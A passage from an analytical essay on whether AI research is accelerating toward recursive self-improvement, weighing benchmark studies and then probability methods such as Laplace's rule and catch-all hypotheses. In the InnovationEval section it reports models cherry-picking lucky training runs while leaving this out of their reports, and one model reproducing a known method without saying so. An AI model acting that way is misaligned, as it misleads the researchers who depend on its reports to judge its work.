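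Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment or see the full version, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check the basis for METR's report that it saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration.

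Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Training compute also makes models more capable, and it was not growing faster than before, so better algorithms had to account for the whole acceleration. She estimates that they would have to arrive two to three times as fast. She then assumes that research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that

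research output = √(labour × computing power).

With computing power fixed, doubling the output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easier ideas faster. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but the formula is an assumption, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

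Even a tenfold gain would not show that AI was coming up with the ideas. Suppose a researcher spends 90% of her time writing code, running experiments and fixing errors, and 10% thinking about what to try. If AI reduced the first part to nothing, she would get through ten times as many projects without any ideas from AI. METR's assessment is strong evidence that AI can speed up research when people supply the ideas, but weaker evidence about whether AI could supply them. The redactions make it hard to know how much weaker.

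In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson calls the assessment strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. More labour has already doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power stopping it, which rules out the strictest view of the computing bottleneck. But the shortage could still come later, or the best new algorithms might only work on larger computers.

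Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the company's October report, which found no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. But on 29 November, The News International reported an interview in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

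Both statements could be true, especially if Kavukcuoglu was using the broad definition of the term. AI's contribution may also have grown between October and late November. But the October finding came from a measured index, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. The finding also shows that a company can use AI for most of its coding without progressing noticeably faster.

### Inventing a training method

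Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests the disputed ability more directly, by measuring whether an AI system can find a method as good as one that human researchers found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The SDPO paper came out too recently for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 to have learned about it in training. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and had to invent a post-training method (one applied after pretraining) that would beat a strong existing one.

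Neither model's method came close to SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared methods after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced essentially no improvement.

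Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. This works because training is partly random. If a useless method's scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true mean. The models knew this, and Fable 5 gave the hope of a luckier score as its only reason for repeating runs. Its final report barely touched on the practice, while Sol's left it out altogether.

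Newer models came out while Epoch was preparing its results, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments went badly. When Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it still did not match the original result. A shortage of ideas therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also struggled to make a good idea work.

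InnovationEval has so far covered only one human discovery, SDPO. SDPO is a published success, and Epoch did not report how often a human team with the same resources would invent something as good. Many would presumably fail. Fable 5 may also have been an unfair test, because Anthropic had deliberately limited how much the model would help with frontier AI development. Owen and Bye think progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

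Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *MLS-Bench*, a broader test with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, to distinguish inventing a better method from tuning an old one. An agent may change only one part of a system, such as the formula that training minimises. It cannot raise its score by using a bigger model, training for longer or altering the test. Lyu and colleagues checked that they could reproduce strong human methods within these limits, so agents had room to express good ideas.

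An agent has to improve results in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The best human method scores 0.5 on each measure. The final score is a geometric mean, so a trick that works in only one setting gains little. With two settings, for example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3.

Lyu and colleagues found that agents were far from reliably beating human methods and were better at tuning than at invention. Giving them more attempts, computing power or background information did not remove this weakness, which lay partly in planning experiments and interpreting the results. Human experts who read the agents' work rarely found a truly new mechanism. The five models that attempted all 140 tasks, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are now several generations old, so these results are better evidence of which abilities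 develop later than of what the newest models can do.

A more recent test suggests the difficulty remains. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a November benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges. Agents had 12 hours to design their own experiments and choose their own measures of success, and all five models fell short of the target.

### Research without a score

InnovationEval and MLS-Bench gave agents a score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave them no such target in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed too much for a model to handle. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for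 model use and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature searches, repairs to broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses impressed the reviewers and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and moved on to less interesting ones. The agent studying personas had planned up to 48 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and spent most of the remaining time arguing that no good method existed. One reviewer called that conclusion a "huge leap" from a few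 failed attempts.

The agents also made poor use of useful criticism. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts about fifteen times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the project. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

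Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this could be good news for AI developers. If models can recognise bad research better than they can produce good research, developers could use the models' reviews as a reward in training, which would make open-ended research a little more like a verifiable task. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

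Two failures are a small sample. Before the study, twelve of its collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent would produce a paper worth at least a weak acceptance. If the two attempts were independent, both would fail 49% of the time at that rate, and 81% of the time if the true chance were only 10%, so the result favours the lower figure by less than two to one. The agents' logs are more informative than the scores because they show similar mistakes in both projects. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and saw many of the same failures, although Sol ran out of money instead of leaving it unspent.

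The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released their records for the project that is already public, so others can judge whether this affected the result.

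Later tests give some reason to think that these weaknesses are shrinking. Kirgis and colleagues had supported their findings by citing a complex board game at which Opus 4.8 and other models did not improve even after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models have improved substantially over ten games. Learning a board game is very different from doing research, but both involve learning from failed attempts.

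*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, comes closest to contradicting Kirgis and colleagues. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, models and human experts designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. Efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

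Opus 5.5 is newer than the model in the two rejected projects, which may explain some of the difference. The tests also measure different skills. In TasteVal, the organisers chose the questions, and a model had to find the most informative next experiment. The agents in the rejected projects were reasonably good at starting work on a question they were given, but did worse when their first ideas failed and they had to redesign the project. Choosing experiments well is an important part of research taste, and AI may already be better at it than most experts, but eight tasks do not show that it can redesign a failing project successfully.

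METR found a similar pattern in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and by November public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of computer-checkable tasks. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which is part of its own staff's work. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. Models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower starting level.

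The same gap appears in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

### From mathematics to AI research

Patel accepts much of this evidence but still expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months. He says he changed his mind over about three months, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve any high-school competition problems, and two years later they were solving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. They did this without being able to ask deep questions or invent new fields. He concludes that AI can make enormous progress in a subject without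 the abilities that critics consider essential.

He then argues that AI research needs those abilities even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so an important new concept may be worth more to them than a hundred proofs. AI companies mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and care little about why the methods work. A system that tried thousands of ideas from neighbouring fields would therefore be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, since many researchers already knew that attention was useful.

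On this view, a breakthrough differs from an incremental improvement partly in how many combinations somebody has tried. But it is easier to see which parts belong together after someone has combined them. A system choosing from 100 known techniques could form 161,700 different groups of three. It could test them all if each test took little compute, but a group that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and large training runs are expensive. This is why Lyu and colleagues required methods to work in several settings. A system with good judgement would not have to try every combination, but the argument was supposed to work without assuming good judgement.

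Checking is also less reliable in AI research than in mathematics. Lean will reject a false proof however many times a model submits it, but a useless training method will eventually appear to work by chance if it is tested repeatedly. The agents in InnovationEval had a clear numerical goal and still wasted much of their effort on chance variation. Developers can reduce the problem by repeating tests under fixed rules, as human researchers do, but this takes more computing power.

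Patel's critic Cindy Wu objected that researchers have to define a good measure before anyone can improve a model's score on it, and that defining one is most of the difficulty in building general AI. If the measure is poor, a model can score higher without getting better at what the score is meant to represent. Patel replied that good measures already exist. One is a model's skill at predicting text it has not seen, which researchers have used to guide progress in pretraining for years. Others would suit any paradigm, such as how quickly an AI system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

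The last of these is a striking test but a poor guide for everyday research, because a system would fail it until it was already extraordinary. The video game test is more practical, and it measures the weakness at learning new tasks that many critics consider fundamental. If researchers can measure that weakness easily, an AI system might reduce it by trial and error before anyone understands its cause. Verifiable research could then find a missing paradigm, which is what people who raise the objection from undiscovered ideas doubt.

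Patel also has a reply to Wu's criticism that he treated data too lightly. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expert knowledge of other subjects, so AI agents might be able to do it too. This fits the incremental version of the self-improvement argument, though the study covers only public data and one phase of training.

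The other side has evidence that success on verifiable tasks does not spread automatically. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's August finding is also a problem for Patel's argument. If AI research resembles mathematics, the public contests to train a small language model as fast as possible should have been among the first places where progress accelerated. AI systems had made five recorded contributions to the best-known contest by August, but METR could not tell whether progress had accelerated. Kirgis and colleagues do cite a company whose agents beat its human baseline in a version of the same contest, so the evidence is mixed.

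Patel claims, however, that a system good only at AI research could build a successor that is good at much more, so his argument does not require narrow skills to spread by themselves. The Transformer first succeeded in translation, but it later improved image generation and many other things. Researchers developed reasoning models on mathematics and coding problems, and these models also turned out to be useful elsewhere. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research, and that agents might therefore speed up AI development greatly without ever being able to write a good conference paper.

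Premise 3 is therefore much weaker against the incremental version of the argument than it was a year ago. AI systems are already finding efficiency gains, and METR thinks they account for most of one company's acceleration. The premise is still fairly strong against the new-paradigm version. The proofs show that AI systems can find original ideas when people give them a precise goal, but no public test has shown one finding a substantially better way for machines to learn.

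### Results that would change minds

Both main studies of AI's research ability have larger follow-ups planned. Owen and Bye plan to repeat InnovationEval with other discoveries, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more unpublished papers. Critics who rely on premise 3 should change their minds if agents matched several human methods they could not have seen, honestly described how they did it, and produced papers that expert reviewers accepted without knowing who or what wrote them. Giving human teams the same tests and budgets would help, because the critics' case is much weaker if most people also fail.

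Patel and others who expect AI research to follow mathematics should lower their confidence if new models keep improving on verifiable tasks but fail the repeated tests through 2027 and 2028. It would also count against them if public results in optimisation had not improved, provided people had by then spent as much on it as they have on finding software flaws. A second assessment of Anthropic would count against them too if it found that progress had returned to its old rate despite heavier use of AI. Publishing some of the evidence that Anthropic redacted could change either side's view, especially if it showed who had thought of the most valuable recent improvements.

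The clearest evidence for the new-paradigm version would be a learning method that an AI system proposed and a leading company then adopted because it beat the Transformer at full scale. A year or two without such a method would be only weak evidence against it, since human researchers have not replaced the Transformer since 2017.

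## How to put a probability on discoveries nobody can describe

Step 4 of the objection is that confidence in an intelligence explosion should be low. To judge this, we need either a way to assign a probability to discoveries nobody can describe or a good reason not to assign one. Statisticians and philosophers have developed several methods for events that have never happened and possibilities that nobody has listed. None requires a description of the missing idea, but each depends heavily on an assumption that the available data cannot settle.

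### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, describe his answer as the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of reasoning after Bayes's own. A Bayesian gives each possibility a starting probability, called a prior, and revises it as evidence comes in.

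Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After *n* trials that all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is then 1/(*n* + 2). This is the fraction of successes you get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the *n* real failures.

To look further ahead, she multiplies the chances of continued failure. After 70 failures, the chance of another is 71/72, the chance of one more after that is 72/73, and so on up to 80/81 for the tenth. Almost everything cancels, which leaves 71/81. In general, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

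*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

With *n* = 70 and *m* = 10, this is 10/81, or about 12%.

AI researchers have tried since 1956 to build a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives them a 12% chance of succeeding in the next ten years. The same rule gives a 50% chance that somebody will replace the Transformer in the next ten years, because there have been only nine failures since 2017. The estimates differ only because the number of failures differs, and the rule doesn't account for how hard either problem is.

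The rule does worst at the start of a record. In 1956, it would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, and gets a 50% chance that the building would collapse within a year. The rule is more reasonable when the length of the record is the main evidence available, as in the essay's example of how long Christianity will last.

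Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and calculates a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 52%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that does not depend on the unit. After *T* years without a success, it puts the chance of no success in the next *t* years at 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). After 70 years of failure, the correction makes little difference. The chance of success in the next ten years is 11% counting in decades, 12.3% counting in years and 12.5% with the corrected formula.

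Laplace's prior gives zero probability to a goal being impossible, which is a more serious problem for the self-improvement debate. The historian of statistics Sandy Zabell (1989) describes how this troubled philosophers in the early twentieth century. Zabell's example is an urn of *n* balls from which someone has drawn *m*, all of them black. Under the prior, the chance that every ball in the urn is black is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1), so after 70 black balls from an urn of 1,000 it is about 7%. By the same reasoning, someone who had watched mathematicians fail for 70 years to square the circle, which is impossible, would have been 93% sure that they would succeed within the next thousand years.

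She can fix this by setting aside some probability for "never", but doing so changes the forecast a lot. Suppose she starts with a 10% chance that the goal is impossible and applies Laplace's rule to the other 90%. The rule makes early success so likely that 70 years of failure would be very surprising unless the goal were impossible. Those failures therefore raise the probability of "never" from 10% to 89%. The chance of success in the next ten years is then 1.4%, compared with 12% under Laplace's rule alone.

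### Starting from a lower chance

Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people know this before they begin one. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, builds this knowledge into the prior. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*),

where *v* controls how much each failure changes the estimate. A small *v* means that she was unsure how hard the problem was, so failures teach her a lot. For example, if she starts at 1/100 and sees 50 years of failure, the estimate falls to 1/600 with *v* = 0.1 but only to 1/105 with *v* = 10. Davidson finds the first change too large and the second too small, and mostly uses *v* = 1, which gives 1/150.

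With *v* = 1, the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice is *N* = 300, which gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of success in the ten years following 70 years of failure.

He chose 1/300 by looking at groups of comparable cases. One group is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then adjusts for having picked successes. Another group is well-known mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians have resolved about one in 170 each year. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 is reasonable.

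The estimate also depends on the start date. Davidson considers 1956, when AI became a field, but also 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols. The table shows the chance of success in the ten years after 2026, calculated with his formula.

| Chance of success in the first year | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
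|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2.6% | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| 1/100 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The choice of start date makes a tenfold difference to the estimate under Laplace's prior, but very little under the most sceptical prior. Someone who always expected the problem to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure, so the exact number of decades hardly matters. Very early start dates also exaggerate the evidence of failure, because few people were then working on anything relevant. Davidson adjusts for the slower progress of earlier times and counts the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 as only about 140 to 220 modern years.

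This limits what a critic can infer from the fact that nobody has made a discovery yet. On Davidson's central numbers, 70 years of failure reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370, a fall of less than a fifth. Someone who wants a figure near 1% has to argue that the problem looked extraordinarily hard before anyone tried it. A first-year chance of 1/1000, for example, means even odds that the discovery takes more than about a thousand years. That may be right, but the record of failure does not establish it. Failure can count for more if the critic thinks the discovery may be impossible, but how much depends on her prior. If she reserves 10% for "never" and uses Davidson's 1/300 for the rest, the 70 years raise "never" only to 12%.

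Davidson compares his question to one about a person who has been in isolation since 1956 and hears each year only how much research people are doing and whether human-level AI exists yet. In 2026 she would not know that AI systems were writing most of some companies' code or solving mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Davidson acknowledges that his method leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are, which some people consider the most important evidence. He offers the result as a starting point to be updated with other evidence, so 2.6% is not a sensible forecast for someone who has been following the news.

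### Counting something other than years

A year in which thousands of people work on a problem should probably count for more than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial. In 2021, his central estimate for human-level AI by 2036 was about 4% when he counted years and 8% when he counted research, because AI research was growing faster than research in general. Counting increases in the computing power used for the largest training run gave 15%. He combined the three approaches, gave some weight to the goal being impossible, and reached 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

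The higher figures come from predicting that many trials will happen soon. In one computing scenario that Davidson called conservative, the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. Developers were spending more than that within a few years. If computing power is what matters, many of the trials he expected by 2036 have already happened without yet producing human-level AI. They have produced much more capable systems, but his method cannot take that progress into account.

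Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applies Laplace's rule more directly to self-improvement. He compares processes that design minds by how many designs they try and how intelligently they choose them. Natural selection tried perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms with no intelligence, while human engineers had tried far fewer designs with a great deal of it. Neither had set off an intelligence explosion, but an AI system could fall between them, trying more designs than engineers do and choosing them more intelligently than natural selection does. Each new system that combines search and intelligence in a way no earlier system has matched counts as one trial under Laplace's rule.

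None of the crossings so far had started an explosion, so Yudkowsky concludes that the next one has much less than a 50% chance of doing so. The chance that *some* crossing will start one over the next few decades is much higher. For example, if there have been 50 crossings, the rule gives a chance of about 2% that the next one will start an explosion, and about 50% that at least one of the next 50 will.

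This usefully corrects the idea that each new model's failure to explode shows that none ever will. But nobody has a list of crossings, and someone who counted 500 instead of 50 would get about 9% for the next 50. The rule also gives every crossing equal weight, so an early program that improved computer code counts as much as a current model that designs experiments, although the current model is clearly more likely to start a loop. And because it is still Laplace's rule, it makes an eventual explosion certain if the crossings continue for long enough.

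### Waiting for several breakthroughs

The steady-flow version of the self-improvement argument needs new ideas repeatedly, so the chance of a single success is not enough. A standard way to model repeated events is to assume that they occur independently at a constant average rate, as Sevilla and Erdil do for large earthquakes in Chile. If breakthroughs arrive at a rate of λ a year, the chance of at least *k* in *t* years is

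1 − e^(−λ*t*) × [1 + λ*t* + (λ*t*)²/2! + … + (λ*t*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!].

Suppose a breakthrough arrives every five years on average, so λ is 0.2 per year. The expected number over ten years is two, with an 86% chance of at least one and a 32% chance of at least three. If AI triples the rate, the expected number rises to six and the chance of at least three rises to 94%.

These figures are for any three breakthroughs. The self-improvement loop might instead need three specific ones, such as a better way to learn from few examples, a way to keep learning after training, and a way to judge research that has no score. The table assumes that each arrives at a third of the overall rate. In the last row, work on each breakthrough can't start until the previous one exists.

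| What the loop needs within ten years | 0.2 breakthroughs a year | 0.6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one breakthrough | 86% | over 99% |
| Any three | 32% | 94% |
| Three particular ones, in any order | 12% | 65% |
| Three particular ones, in a fixed order | 3% | 32% |

The right-hand column assumes that AI systems can find breakthroughs, which anyone who accepts premise 3 would dispute. METR's findings about Anthropic do not settle this, because people may have supplied the ideas. Using the tripled rate to argue that the loop will produce much better systems would also be circular if AI could triple the rate only once those systems existed.

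Even the left-hand column assumes a rate that nobody has measured. Sevilla and Erdil allow for this by putting the chance of no more events in the next *t* years at (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*), where *S* is the number of events in the *T* years since the first one. A person who counts only AlexNet in 2012 and the Transformer in 2017 as recent breakthroughs has two in 14 years, so the chance of another within ten years is 66%. If she adds the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, the chance rises to 80%. What she counts as a breakthrough changes the answer by 14 percentage points before she considers any evidence about the future.

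Breakthroughs may not be independent either. One good idea can make others easier to find, which would produce crowded periods and long gaps. Ten years with no breakthroughs and ten years with a great many would then both be more likely than under the model.

### Possibilities that are not on the list

So far the forecaster has known what would count as success. She may also want to compare explanations or scenarios when she suspects that nobody has thought of the right one. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning does not let her account for that suspicion, because her probabilities for the listed possibilities add up to 100%. Anything unlisted therefore has a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

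In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) illustrate the danger with a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for salmonella. She believes each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it does not. All five tests are positive, which has a chance of one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in 3,000 if it is careless. If she initially thought the kitchen was equally likely to be careful or careless, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that it is careless.

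Then she wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would have made every test positive. The results are 3,125 times as likely if the strips were contaminated as if the kitchen is careless. If she starts by considering all three explanations equally likely, the probability that the kitchen is careless falls to about 0.03%. The only mistake in her earlier calculation was leaving out an explanation.

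In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a **catch-all hypothesis**, "something not on my list", to the theories under consideration. Each new theory then gets its probability from the catch-all, which the philosopher John Earman later described as shaving the theory off. Earman worried that after enough shaving, the catch-all would have so little probability left that new theories would start with almost none.

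A more basic difficulty is that the catch-all has no clear **likelihood**, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. If *c* is the catch-all's prior and *x* is its likelihood, Bayes's theorem makes the probability of a listed hypothesis *H* after evidence *E*

P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / [sum of P(*Hᵢ*) × P(*E* | *Hᵢ*) over the listed hypotheses + *c* × *x*].

The inspector can fill in everything except *c* and *x*. Suppose that, before thinking of the strips, she gives the catch-all 1% and divides the rest equally between the two kitchens. After five positive tests, the catch-all rises to 98% if unlisted explanations would make that result certain, but falls below 0.01% if they would give it a one-in-a-million chance. She can't choose between these figures without saying what the explanations are, which would mean they were no longer unlisted.

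In a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2014), the statistician Leonard Savage told another statistician, George Barnard, that a "something else" hypothesis would work well enough if people could honestly believe it was improbable. In a further exchange in *G.A. Barnard* (2017), Dennis Lindley suggested giving other hypotheses a probability of ε, the letter mathematicians use for very small quantities, and reasoning as usual about the rest. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance". He added that people could not then compare a probability from one experiment with one from another.

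Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this and leave both of the catch-all's numbers unspecified. The inspector can then say that the evidence favours a careless kitchen over a careful one by more than three million to one, because the unknown terms cancel when she divides one probability by the other. But she can't say how probable either is overall. If she wants to report a single number, she has to add "assuming that the truth is on my list".

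Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether steadily rising test scores make it more likely that an undiscovered method will replace large neural networks. If the method resembles what Byrnes expects, early versions will look irrelevant and today's scores are little evidence about it. If it will grow out of current models, the scores may already reflect some of its parts. Because "an undiscovered method" covers both cases, it doesn't determine how probable the rise in scores would be if such a method were coming. The forecaster can still ask whether somebody will find a method that does a specified job by 2040, but she has no principled way to adjust her answer when new evidence arrives, and much of the argument about AI self-improvement needs that qualification.

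The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that we should take the catch-all seriously because scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when other theories, equally well supported by the evidence, had not occurred to them. Stanford calls these missed theories **unconceived alternatives**. Charles Darwin, for example, seems never to have considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

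*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains that unconceived alternatives threaten inference by elimination, in which people rule out the available theories until one remains and conclude that it is true. Both sides in the self-improvement debate sometimes reason this way. A critic may rule out bigger models, better data and more reinforcement learning, then conclude that nothing will work. A defender may answer every named obstacle and conclude that nothing will stop the self-improvement loop. Stanford's historical examples are a reason to distrust both conclusions, but they concern theories about nature and provide no estimate of how many unconceived methods there are for building a machine.

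### Estimating kinds that nobody has seen

In one situation, people can use data alone to estimate the probability of something they have never seen. The method is named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the same Good who wrote about ultraintelligent machines. If exactly *s* kinds of thing have turned up only once in *n* observations, the **Good–Turing estimate** of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is *s*/*n*.

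Suppose a naturalist catches 20 butterflies on an island. Nine belong to one species, six to another and two to a third, and the other three are each the only one of their species she caught. The estimated chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species she has not caught is 3/20, or 15%.

To see why this works, imagine hiding each butterfly in turn and asking whether its species would be new to someone who had seen only the other 19. It would be new only for the three butterflies that are the only ones of their species. A randomly chosen butterfly would therefore have belonged to a new species 15% of the time, and the next butterfly should have about the same chance.

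The estimate shows that it is possible to put a probability on something nobody can describe, but it is hard to apply to discoveries. Biologists largely agree about which butterflies belong to the same species, but there is no agreed way to sort ideas. A historian who listed 20 important advances in AI would get an estimate of 100% if she treated each one as unique, and 0% if she put them all under "better ways to train neural networks".

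The method also assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. This is reasonable for butterflies on an island, since catching one barely changes what is left, but a discovery changes what people look for next and what they can find. Even if we had a good estimate of the chance that the next important advance will be of a new kind, we would not know when it will arrive or whether it will help AI improve itself.

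### When a new possibility comes to mind

When the naturalist catches a new species, she has to revise her beliefs to include it. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies a rule called **reverse Bayesianism** to cases like this. Under this rule, she lowers the probabilities of all the old species by the same proportion to make room for the new one.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the rule in 2013. If P is a person's probabilities before she thinks of the new possibility and P⁺ is her probabilities afterwards, then for any two incompatible possibilities *A* and *B* that she already had in mind,

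P⁺(*A*) / P⁺(*B*) = P(*A*) / P(*B*).

Suppose a forecaster lists three outcomes for 2040. She gives a 20% chance that incremental research will have carried AI far beyond human ability, a 50% chance that progress will have slowed for lack of ideas, and a 30% chance that it will have slowed for lack of hardware. She then reads Byrnes's argument about brain-like AI, which had never occurred to her, and gives a 10% chance to a sudden jump by that route. Under reverse Bayesianism, she should reduce each of her old figures by a tenth, to 18%, 45% and 27%. Her total for AI far beyond human ability rises from 20% to 28%. If she had instead thought of a new obstacle and given it 10%, the total would have fallen to 18%.

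The rule doesn't give the forecaster a way to arrive at the 10%. It also cannot apply directly to the question most people care about. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that if the rule covered both a claim and its negation, their probabilities could never change. So the forecaster can use it to compare particular routes and obstacles, but her overall figure will rise or fall depending on the new idea.

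Steele and Stefánsson also argue that the rule fails whenever the new idea is relevant to comparing the old ones. Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions about whether the measured speed of light would depend on how fast the observer was moving. Einstein's special relativity added a new theory and also changed the relative probabilities of those older claims. In a more ordinary example, a man going to a cinema wonders whether it will show a thriller or a comedy. He then realizes that films differ in how difficult their language is. He thinks the owner prefers simple language and associates simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

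The forecaster's case may be similar. If Byrnes persuades her that brain-like AI could run on modest hardware, a hardware shortage may seem a less likely cause of a slowdown than before, and she should not keep the old ratio of 50 to 30.

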